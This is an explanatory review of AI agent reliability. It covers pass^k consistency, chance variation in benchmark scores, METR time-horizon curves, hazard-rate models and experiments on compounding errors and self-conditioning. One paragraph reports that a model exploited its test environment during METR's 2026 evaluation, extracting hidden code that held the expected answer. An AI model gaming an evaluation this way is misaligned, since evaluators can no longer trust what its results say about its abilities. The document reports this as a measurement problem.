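Pass^3 rose for all three agents, but so did pass^1, and a higher success rate usually raises pass^3 by itself. The ratio of pass^3 to pass^1 rose from 0.79 to 0.85 for GPT-5 and from 0.87 to 0.92 for Claude, but fell slightly for Kimi, from 0.70 to 0.69. Clear instructions therefore helped all three agents succeed, but made success more repeatable for only two. Some of the inconsistency in the original results came from vague requests, which an agent can reasonably interpret in more than one way.

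Switching off randomness in the model did not make outcomes repeatable. The researchers ran three smaller open models at temperature 0, with routines that give the same result at any batch size. Pass^3 rose from 0.125 to 0.180 for OpenCUA and from 0.152 to 0.205 for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 0.222 to 0.166 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. In all three, pass^3 remained below pass^1, which is possible only if some tasks succeeded on some runs and failed on others. The size of the gaps shows that this happened on at least 12 to 19% of tasks, depending on the model. With decoding fixed, the most likely remaining source of variation is the environment, such as a window that takes longer to load on some runs.

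Cosmetic changes to the desktop had a similar effect on some agents. They lowered Claude's pass^3 from 0.612 to 0.557, a statistically significant drop. GPT-5's fell from 0.454 to 0.416, which was not statistically significant, and Kimi's barely changed.

Giving an agent a plan based on its earlier runs had mixed results. After two rounds of planning that started from the clarified instructions, pass^3 rose from 0.576 to 0.651 for GPT-5 and from 0.382 to 0.424 for Kimi, but fell from 0.673 to 0.662 for Claude. The planning step used information about which earlier runs had actually succeeded, which an agent in ordinary use would often lack.

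Knowing when a run has failed helps agents succeed more consistently, even without a plan. When a simulated user told the agents only that they had failed and let them retry up to five times, pass^3 on the original instructions rose to 0.557 for GPT-5, 0.668 for Claude and 0.496 for Kimi. With a reliable check, agents can therefore consistently solve some of the tasks that pass@k counts as successes but that they would otherwise solve only in some runs.

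### How much does a benchmark score vary by chance?

Bjarnason and colleagues scored each complete pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each of the twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, the standard deviation of these scores was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points. To tell whether cascading early differences add to this spread, we need to know how large it would be without them.

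If runs of different tasks are independent, the variances of the individual results add up. The standard deviation of a score over N tasks is then

√((pass^1 − pass^2) / N)

For 500 tasks and a difference of 0.1 between pass^1 and pass^2, the standard deviation of the score across runs is 1.4 points. The largest possible value is 2.2 points, which occurs when the agent has a 50% chance of solving each task. The observed spreads are below this limit.

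The paper doesn't make this comparison, but its published figures allow a closer check. If p is the chance that one run of a task succeeds, the chance that five runs have mixed results is 5v(1 − v), where v = p(1 − p). Since v is never above 0.25, the average of v is between 0.20 and 0.27 times the share of tasks with mixed results, which is pass@5 minus pass^5.

| Agent | Mixed results in five runs | pass^1 − pass^2 | Expected standard deviation | Observed |
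|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 37.4% | 0.075–0.100 | 1.2–1.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Devstral 2, minimal scaffold | 27.1% | 0.054–0.072 | 1.0–1.2 points | 1.1 points |

The observed values fit independent runs well, especially since a standard deviation estimated from ten scores is typically off by about a quarter.

This spread can't show whether differences compound within a run. A pass-or-fail result with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), whatever happened during the run. Compounding could change p, but it adds no variance beyond p(1 − p). A spread clearly larger than this formula predicts would suggest another cause, such as a server problem that affects many tasks in the same pass.

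Even ordinary chance is enough to make small improvements hard to detect. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, single scores from two equally good agents differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many passes each agent needs with the formula

n ≥ 2((z₁ + z₂)σ/Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and Δ is the true difference. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84.

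| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Detecting a one-point improvement at the middle value takes 36 passes per agent, or 36,000 task attempts for the two agents together. Detecting an improvement half that size takes roughly four times as many runs.

More runs reduce only the uncertainty about these 500 tasks. If the tasks are a sample from a larger population, the variance between tasks also contributes to the error. For DeepSWE this variance is between 0.13 and 0.15, which leaves a standard error of about 1.6 to 1.7 points that only more tasks can reduce. When two agents attempt the same tasks, part of this error cancels in the comparison, because tasks that are hard for one are often hard for the other.

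Chance can also change how models rank. For each of four models, Mehta drew one of the ten runs of each HotpotQA question, then ranked the models by accuracy, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 29.3% of these simulated evaluations, the ranking differed from the one based on all runs.

The misranking rate depends on the gaps between the models. Claude and GPT-5 were 1.9 points apart, at 81.5% and 79.6%, and Llama and Gemini were 1.5 points apart, at 73.7% and 72.2%. A swap within either pair counts as a misranking. If swaps occurred only within these pairs and were equally likely in each, each pair would swap about 16% of the time. Models ten points apart would almost never swap on 200 questions. Mehta's interval of 28.4 to 30.1% understates the uncertainty because it reflects only the number of simulated evaluations. A different set of 200 questions could change both the gaps and the misranking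 rate.

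## How much can success rates on tasks of different lengths reveal about error growth?

If errors compound during a run, an agent's success rate should fall faster with task length than it would if every step carried the same risk. Success rates at different task lengths might therefore reveal compounding, which the spread of repeated benchmark scores can't. To detect it, we need to know how quickly success would fall without it.

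### The independent-error baseline

Suppose each step has the same probability e of an error that makes the task fail, whatever happened before. The agent gets through the first step with probability 1 − e, through the first two with probability (1 − e)(1 − e), and through all T steps with probability

S(T) = (1 − e)^T

With e = 1%, the success rate is 61% at 50 steps, 37% at 100 and 13% at 200. It halves every 69 steps, so an agent that has survived 69 steps has an even chance of surviving the next 69. With e = 0.1%, the rate halves every 693 steps.

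A low success rate on long tasks therefore does not show that errors compound. An agent whose errors compound would do worse than this baseline. If its error rate started at 1% and rose by 0.01 percentage points with each step, the rate would reach 3% by step 200. The agent would then succeed on 53% of 50-step tasks, 22% of 100-step tasks and 2% of 200-step tasks.

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing agents, because some of the models in Mehta's study took several times as many steps as others on the same software tasks. Researchers therefore often measure a task's length in time. If we divide a task of length t into n short pieces, each of which fails with probability λt/n, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λt/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches

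S(t) = exp(−λt) = 2^(−t/h)

where λ is the hazard, the rate of failure at a point in the task given no failure before it, and h = ln 2/λ is the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If the hazard changes during the task, λt becomes the total hazard accumulated up to t. Success then falls faster than the baseline if the hazard rises, and more slowly if it falls.

### Time horizons

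Much of the data on success and task length comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They defined a task's length as the time skilled people took to complete it, averaged over successful attempts. A three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task asks for a thirtyfold speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted the results with the log-logistic curve

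S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are four to one, which is h × 4^(−1/β).

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

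Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks and new estimates for 14 models. Newer models soon reached the limits of that set too. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR warns on its results page that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

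Cheating further complicates the estimates. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model exploited the test environment, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. An agent that does this can pass a long task without working through it, so its success is weak evidence of how errors accumulate.

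METR published another update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new evaluations of public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the added tasks as more open-ended and much longer, with estimated human completion times. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

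These trends describe how h grows from one model to the next. They don't show whether errors compound, because that would appear in the shape of a single agent's curve, and h could double every few months whatever that curve's shape.

### The half-life proposal

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that METR's results follow the baseline, with a constant hazard per minute of human time. The 50% horizon would then be the agent's half-life. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day's part, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

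Ord saw this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent must complete, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. The exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. But Ord compared the curves by eye, and he offered the pattern as a rough regularity.

The proposal makes a testable prediction about higher success rates. With a constant hazard, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is

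ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

so the 80% horizon should be 3.1 times shorter. The 90% horizon should be about 7 times shorter, and the 99% horizon about 70 times. An early version of METR's paper gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. In the later version, Kwa and colleagues report that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Success therefore falls more gradually with length than one constant hazard would predict.

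This test is indirect because METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve, so the ratio between them gives no information beyond β. A ratio of four corresponds to a β of 1, and a ratio of six to a β of about 0.77.

The slope also depends on the data and the fitting method. METR's figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5 (quoted by the forum user tdo, 2025, in *tdko's Shortform*). *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted the same kind of curve to METR's public records, and its slopes imply a ratio for GPT-5 of 3.5 in the older release of the data and 5.7 in the newer one. Across the paper's fits for leading models in both releases, the implied ratios range from 3.5 to 9.8. All are above 3.1, though the paper gives no confidence intervals for the slopes.

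A gentle slope may also come from how the difficulty of METR's tasks increases with length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. An agent's success rate is therefore nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which makes the fitted curve less steep. A change in what the tasks demand would produce this pattern even if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout each run.

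### A falling hazard

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him. Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale, and κ determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is proportional to t^(κ−1), so it is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is greater than 1 and falls if κ is less than 1. Ord reports κ values clustered around 0.6 for AI models and about 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time t doubles.

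Here is what these shapes would mean for three agents that all have a 50% horizon of one hour:

| κ | Success on 6-minute tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 6% | 19 minutes |
| 0.6 | 84% | 20% | 9 minutes |
| 0.37 | 74% | 31% | 3 minutes |

A lower κ means more success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and less on shorter ones. If a lower κ described single tasks, the risk of failure would be highest at the start of a task. For example, an agent that had understood the request and found the right files would be less likely to fail afterwards.

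Ord was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since adding a parameter always improves a fit. But the models all attempted tasks from the same collection, so their results are not independent. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, which makes the errors in different models' horizons highly correlated. An oddity in the task set could likewise push every model's κ in the same direction.

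The Weibull values also give much the same information as METR's 80% horizons. On a Weibull curve, an 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon corresponds to a κ of about 0.8 to 0.6.

The choice of curve matters most when estimating very reliable performance. According to Ord, the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, but the 99% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time, is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that nobody knows what the 99% horizon is. METR says it doesn't report this figure because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to a few broken ones.

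### Unequal tasks produce the same curve

Suppose that half the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. Within each task, the hazard is constant. The combined results look different:

| Task length | Success, hard tasks | Success, easy tasks | Success, all tasks | Apparent hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.5% |
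| 15 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% | 1.8% |
| 1 hour | 6% | 84% | 45% | 0.6% |
| 4 hours | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0.3% |

The apparent hazard falls by nearly 90%, although the hazard doesn't fall during any individual task. At task lengths near zero, the apparent hazard is the average of the hard and easy tasks' hazards. At longer lengths, the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so the combined curve depends on the easy ones alone.

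Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and demographers have long known that mixing people with different risks of death has the same effect. Zhao proved how far the problem extends for time-horizon curves. The case of β = 1 can be worked out in one line. Let the constant hazard λ vary between tasks with density h·exp(−hλ), so that low hazards are common and high ones rare. Average success at length t is then

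∫ exp(−λt) · h·exp(−hλ) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

where the integral runs over all λ from 0 upwards. This is exactly METR's curve with a slope of 1. Zhao shows that some mixture of constant hazards also produces every curve with a smaller slope. If β is above 1, no such mixture works, because the hazard calculated from the curve first rises, and mixing constant hazards can only make it fall.

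When β is 1, the 80% horizon is exactly four times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues report that it is four to six times shorter. This range rules out a single constant hazard for all tasks, but each task could still have its own constant hazard.

Zhao also allows the hazard to change within a task. Each task has a difficulty Z, and the agent's chance of success on a task of length t is

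p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

where k is the within-task shape. It has the same meaning as κ, except that it describes one task and κ describes the combined curve. Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any k that is at least β, given the right spread of difficulties. A Weibull curve can come from any k that is at least κ. A κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

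There is no upper limit on k because a wider spread of difficulties can always flatten the combined curve. In one simulation, Zhao kept each task's hazard constant but made some tasks harder than others, and a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53. Someone who took that fit to describe single tasks would wrongly conclude that their hazard falls over time.

METR's tasks vary widely in how often a model succeeds at them. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, near GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR says that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a related finding by Nguyen and Fithian that a model's repeated runs of a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

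### What a second run adds

Running each task twice shows how unequal the tasks are, and Zhao uses this to estimate k. The measure is pass^2, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed, calculated separately at each task length. For one task, two independent runs both succeed with probability

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k)·t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every value of Z, so it also holds for the average over tasks:

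pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/k)·t)

If the hazard is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, so requiring two successes lowers the success rate as much as doubling the task length does. If the hazard rises within a task, the second hour of a two-hour run is more likely to contain a failure than the first, so requiring two one-hour successes lowers the success rate less than doubling the length does.

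For a curve with β = 0.8, the three possibilities look identical when each task is run once. They give different values of pass^2 at the 50% horizon:

| Within-task shape k | Hazard during the task | Equivalent increase in length | pass^2 at the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 2.4 times | 0.33 |
| 1 | Constant | 2 times | 0.36 |
| 2 | Rises | 1.4 times | 0.43 |

Pass^2 is the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. At the task length where the agent's average success rate is 50%, pass^2 would be 0.25 if all tasks were equally hard, and 0.5 if the agent always or never solved each one. A value near 0.5 means that the tasks differ greatly in difficulty, which by itself makes the combined success curve much flatter. Success on each single task must then fall steeply with length, or the combined curve would be even flatter than it is.

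METR's description of GPT-5 allows a rough version of this calculation. If GPT-5 always succeeds on a third of the tasks and succeeds about half the time on the mixed third, pass^2 is at least about 0.42. METR's two horizons for GPT-5 imply a slope of about 0.8, so a constant hazard would give a pass^2 of about 0.36. The difference is only weak evidence that k is above 1, because "a third" is rounded and the tasks vary in length.

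The conclusion holds even if the hazard does not follow the Weibull formula. If the average hazard since the start of a task never rises, doubling the task's length at most doubles the accumulated hazard. Requiring two successes exactly doubles it, so two successes are at least as hard to get as one success on a task twice as long. Zhao estimates 1/k as the number of doublings in length that has the same effect as requiring a second success. An estimate clearly below 1 is evidence against a constant or falling average hazard. An estimate above 1 would not prove that the average hazard never rises, because the estimate combines tasks of many lengths and the hazard could rise over part of that range.

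### METR's runs compared in pairs

METR has published individual run results in two releases. The older has 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, and the newer has 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. Zhao estimated 1/k for each model that had at least two runs on at least 60 tasks. The releases share 155 tasks, so agreement between them is not a replication.

In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1, so the data give no evidence that hazards fall within tasks. Many of the intervals are wide, and this result alone doesn't show that hazards stay constant or rise.

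Zhao's results for the leading models cover every model with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, five in the older release and ten in the newer. The estimates below compare only runs from different batches, where a gap of at least an hour between start times separates one batch from the next. Only five of the ten models in the newer release had enough runs in different batches for these estimates.

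| Model | Release | Estimate of 1/k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Older | 0.38 | 0.20–0.76 |
| o3 | Older | 0.39 | 0.17–0.76 |
| GPT-5 | Older | 0.30 | 0.12–0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older | 0.43 | 0.16–0.79 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Older | 0.24 | 0.03–0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Newer | 0.67 | 0.37–1.19 |
| o3 | Newer | 0.46 | 0.21–0.88 |
| GPT-5 | Newer | 0.45 | 0.23–0.82 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Newer | 0.52 | 0.27–0.97 |
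| Claude Opus 4.6 | Newer | 0.57 | 0.28–1.05 |

All five intervals in the older release lie below 1, as do three of the five in the newer one. For GPT-5 in the older release, requiring two successes had about the same effect as making the task 23% longer, whereas under a constant hazard it would have had the same effect as doubling the task's length. The single-run curves for o3 and GPT-5, two of the five older models, already suggested the same thing, because their estimated slopes were slightly above 1.

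Other researchers have found results in the same direction. Zhao cites an analysis of the same records by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who required four successes in a row. Averaged over the models, this requirement shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 in the older release and 2.4 in the newer. If hazards were constant, it would shorten the horizon by a factor of four.

The newer release gives a less stable answer because the result depends on where the human times came from. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of its tasks, METR had no usable times from people attempting the task and used an expert's estimate instead. When Zhao compared all pairs of runs on all tasks, nine of the ten leading models had intervals below 1. No model did when the analysis used only the timed tasks, or only the estimated tasks, for which six models could be analysed. In the older release, three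 of the five intervals stayed below 1 with only timed tasks.

Smaller sets of tasks give wider intervals, which probably explains part of this. But the estimates also changed. Over all the models Zhao could analyse in the newer release, the median of 1/k was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with only the timed tasks and 0.98 with only the estimated ones, though the last median covers fewer models. Both groups could have a higher median than the full set if the proportion of estimated tasks changes with length and the two groups differ in difficulty. Zhao gives this and errors in the human times as possible explanations, but has not settled on one. METR's November update may make the problem worse, because the human times for its long tasks are estimated.

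### What the estimate assumes

The method requires runs of the same task to be independent. If a server fault spoils every run launched on one afternoon, those runs agree for a reason unrelated to the task's difficulty. This raises pass^2, and the hazard falsely appears to rise within tasks. Comparing runs from different batches removes this kind of agreement. Zhao estimated the extra correlation within batches at 0.17 for the five older models, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.82. That interval includes 0.57, which would be enough to bring one of those models' estimates up to 1, so the older result depends on the runs from different batches. Even these could mislead if METR was more likely to repeat a task after certain outcomes.

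The spread of difficulty must also stay the same at every length. This is doubtful for METR's tasks because those under a minute are single-step questions and the longer ones are whole projects. Leaving out the single-step questions did not change the number of leading models with intervals below 1 in either release, but the spread could still change among the longer tasks. In one of Zhao's worked examples, a changing mix of tasks turned a true value of 0.5 into an estimate of 0.32 or 0.70, depending on the mix.

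The estimates also assume that success follows a log-logistic curve, which fits poorly with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty barely changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. When Zhao dropped tasks under 8 minutes, which removed part of that range, four of the five older intervals and nine of the ten newer ones stayed below 1. An analysis that allowed any steadily falling curve gave intervals that all included 1 and were too wide to be informative.

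Random errors in the human times matter less. Depending on their type, they either leave 1/k unchanged or make it too large, which would hide a rising hazard. Zhao did not correct the intervals for the number of models tested, so the chance that at least one interval is misleading is above 5%. AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, though Zhao checked the results and published the scripts. The formula for pass^2 is easy to verify by hand, but the reanalysis would benefit from independent replication.

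Even if all these conditions hold, k is a within-task hazard only if a four-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for three more hours with the same kind of work. METR's tasks come closest to this only by accident, because METR deliberately excludes work that splits into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Nguyen and Fithian's flat range is also hard to explain as a hazard, since an agent would have to face almost no risk between minute 2 and minute 30 of every task. More likely, METR's 30-minute tasks are not much harder for AI than its 2-minute tasks.

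Without this assumption, a k above 1 means only that the chance of failure rises more than proportionally with human time. Longer tasks may demand skills that an agent lacks from the start. If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, its pass^2 would equal its pass^1 and k would be infinite, even if errors never accumulated in any run. The estimates for the older models are partway towards this extreme. For GPT-5, 1/k = 0.30 would mean that the hazard grows about fivefold each time the agent's progress through a task doubles, which is a very steep rise to attribute to compounding errors alone.

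The failed runs that Kwa and colleagues examined also suggest a mixture of causes. In 32 failures by OpenAI's o1, the agent gave up too early in 16, made reasoning errors in 7, and made poor plans or tool choices in 6. An agent may give up because its earlier mistakes have accumulated or because the task was too hard for it from the start, and METR's records count both as a failure on a long task. To distinguish between them, researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths.

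## When only the length of a task changes, does success fall faster than independent errors predict?

Zhao suggests cutting a task off at several points to vary its length, running each version repeatedly, and inserting errors on purpose. A simpler way to vary length is to repeat one kind of step more times. The researcher measures success on short tasks, calculates the success rate that independent errors would produce on longer ones, and compares that with the measured rate. For example, if an agent completes 78% of 8-step tasks and its errors are independent, it gets about 97% of steps right and should complete about 38% of 32-step tasks. Only a rate clearly below 38% would suggest that errors compound.

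The researcher also needs to score every step, because the same runs can give several different error rates. If every error is fatal, the success rate over T steps is

S(T) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

where hₜ is the hazard at step t. Because the hazard counts only first errors, whatever happens after one has no effect on S(T). An error rate averaged over all runs does include those later steps, so it can rise during a task even if the hazard stays flat.

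### A running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model never has to decide what to do next because the sequence of words is given to it. A turn counts as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong.

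Sinha and colleagues ran Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters 100 times each, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with a 99% chance of being right on every turn would take 69 turns to fall below 50%. Falling to 50% in 15 turns requires an average error rate of about 4.5% per turn among runs with no earlier error, so that rate probably rose after the first turn.

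However, the turns differ slightly. The total starts at 0, so the first turn requires a lookup but no real addition. It then tends to drift away from 0, typically reaching several hundred by turn 100, so later turns involve larger numbers. In separate tests, models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two given numbers, but slowly got worse at keeping a running total of given numbers. Part of the decline may therefore come from harder sums.

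### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues considered two reasons why accuracy might fall: the context gets longer, and it fills up with the model's own mistakes. The second effect is called self-conditioning. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Because they compared the same turn under different histories, growing totals can't explain the differences in accuracy.

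With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. This result matters most for the success rate because it estimates the chance of an error when none has happened before. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, so their hazard can hardly have risen by then. But they also became less accurate as the share of errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may happen because language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a record full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely.

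Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the tested models. With thinking on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of only correct ones. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, and the context no longer contained their reasoning from earlier turns. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not prevent self-conditioning. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but this task requires only the last total, while an agent repairing software may need a file it read fifty steps earlier.

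Reasoning models could also process many words in a single reply. GPT-5 still gave the correct sum at least 80% of the time for 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If the hazard were constant, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude about one in 1,900. A single length per model isn't enough to tell whether it was constant. Newer models have since replaced both.

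### When does self-conditioning lower the success rate?

If the first error ruins the task, self-conditioning can't lower the success rate, because it only adds errors to runs that have already failed. It can lower the success rate when a recoverable mistake, such as running a command that fails, makes the agent more likely to make one that ruins the task.

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of a fatal error and a 5% chance of a harmless slip, and that the first slip raises the chance of a fatal error to 3% for the rest of the run. The agent then completes 87% of 10-step tasks. The independent-error baseline therefore predicts 50% for 50-step tasks, but the agent completes only 33%, because it is more likely to have slipped by the later steps of a long task and so to have the higher error rate.

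Sinha and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on the household benchmark ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard. A collection of failed runs also leaves out the agents that made the same early mistake and recovered.

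### Errors that remain in the environment

In the running-total task, an error exists only in the text, but an agent's error usually also changes a file or a database. A corrected history may therefore no longer match the environment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this with two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In their main benchmark, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan with a meal or a venue in each square. They saved 319 runs at a point where the agent had entered a wrong value. They changed the history but not the grid, let each model continue, and checked up to three squares that still needed a correct value.

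| Change to the history | Squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The wrong entry rewritten as the correct one | 44% |
| A note with no useful information | 51% |
| A note giving the error and the correct value | 66% |

Replacing the error in the context with the correct value made the models less successful. A likely reason is that the history then showed the square as finished, while the grid still contained the wrong value. Seeing a past mistake can therefore help an agent, because the mistake may still need fixing.

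This is not a direct test of self-conditioning. GPT-5.5 and Claude were continuing runs saved from other models, so they were not reading their own mistakes. Pakhomov and colleagues also did not vary the number of mistakes in the history. About 71% of the continuations reached the 24-step limit, so some of the differences may reflect how quickly the models worked.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) offers further evidence that past mistakes need not lead to more. It reports that agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of their later errors, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type. Agents may be reusing corrections that worked. But some types of error are probably easier to fix than others, and an agent that can fix an easy type once can probably fix it again.

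Agents built on small models seem to learn less from failure. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why they repeat a tool call that just failed. Clearing the context before retrying is one remedy, but it also removes the information about what went wrong.

### Four hundred records

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured the hazard separately for several kinds of work within one task. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, received 400 short records one at a time. For each record, it had to increase a counter by one, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of the sum. The model's answers, including the wrong ones, stayed in its context.

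In 20 runs, the model never got the counter wrong. Its error rate for copying the code and adding the numbers stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, but its error rate for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards.

Seven of the 20 runs made their first duplicate error before step 200. With a constant hazard, about eight of the remaining 13 should have got through the second half without such an error, but only one did. The success rate therefore fell faster than the constant-hazard baseline. A repeat of the experiment on a different machine showed a similar rise in the hazard.

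Errors rose partly because the codes that were hardest to recognise, those that reappeared after 150 or 300 steps, could only occur late in the run. When a code reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. False alarms also rose, from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740. The model therefore got worse only at the kind of step that required it to remember more and more codes, although Serval's design can't separate the effect of the number of codes from that of the context's length.

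In another experiment, Serval changed one of the model's past answers so that its counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, the later steps would not be errors because each value is one more than the last, but every later value is wrong compared with the true count. When Serval added a reminder of the correct count before each record, the model returned to that count within two steps.

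The share of wrong outputs can be much higher than the chance of a first error at each step. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs. Its hazard, the chance of a first error at each step, was only 0.71%, but 63% of all lines contained a wrong count because the model rarely recovered after losing track. Someone who mistook that 63% for a per-step error rate would expect almost no run to survive even ten steps.

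### A sharp drop within one reply

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* that success fell faster than independent errors predict in every case they tested. They gave GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models tasks that repeat one operation N times, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, or adding two N-digit numbers. The models had no tools, and an answer counted as correct only if every position was right.

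The independent-error baseline fitted all 19 combinations of model and task much worse than curves that stay high at first and then drop sharply. The length at which accuracy collapsed ranged from 7 to 344 positions. Hou and colleagues describe the drop with the formula

S(N) = exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1))

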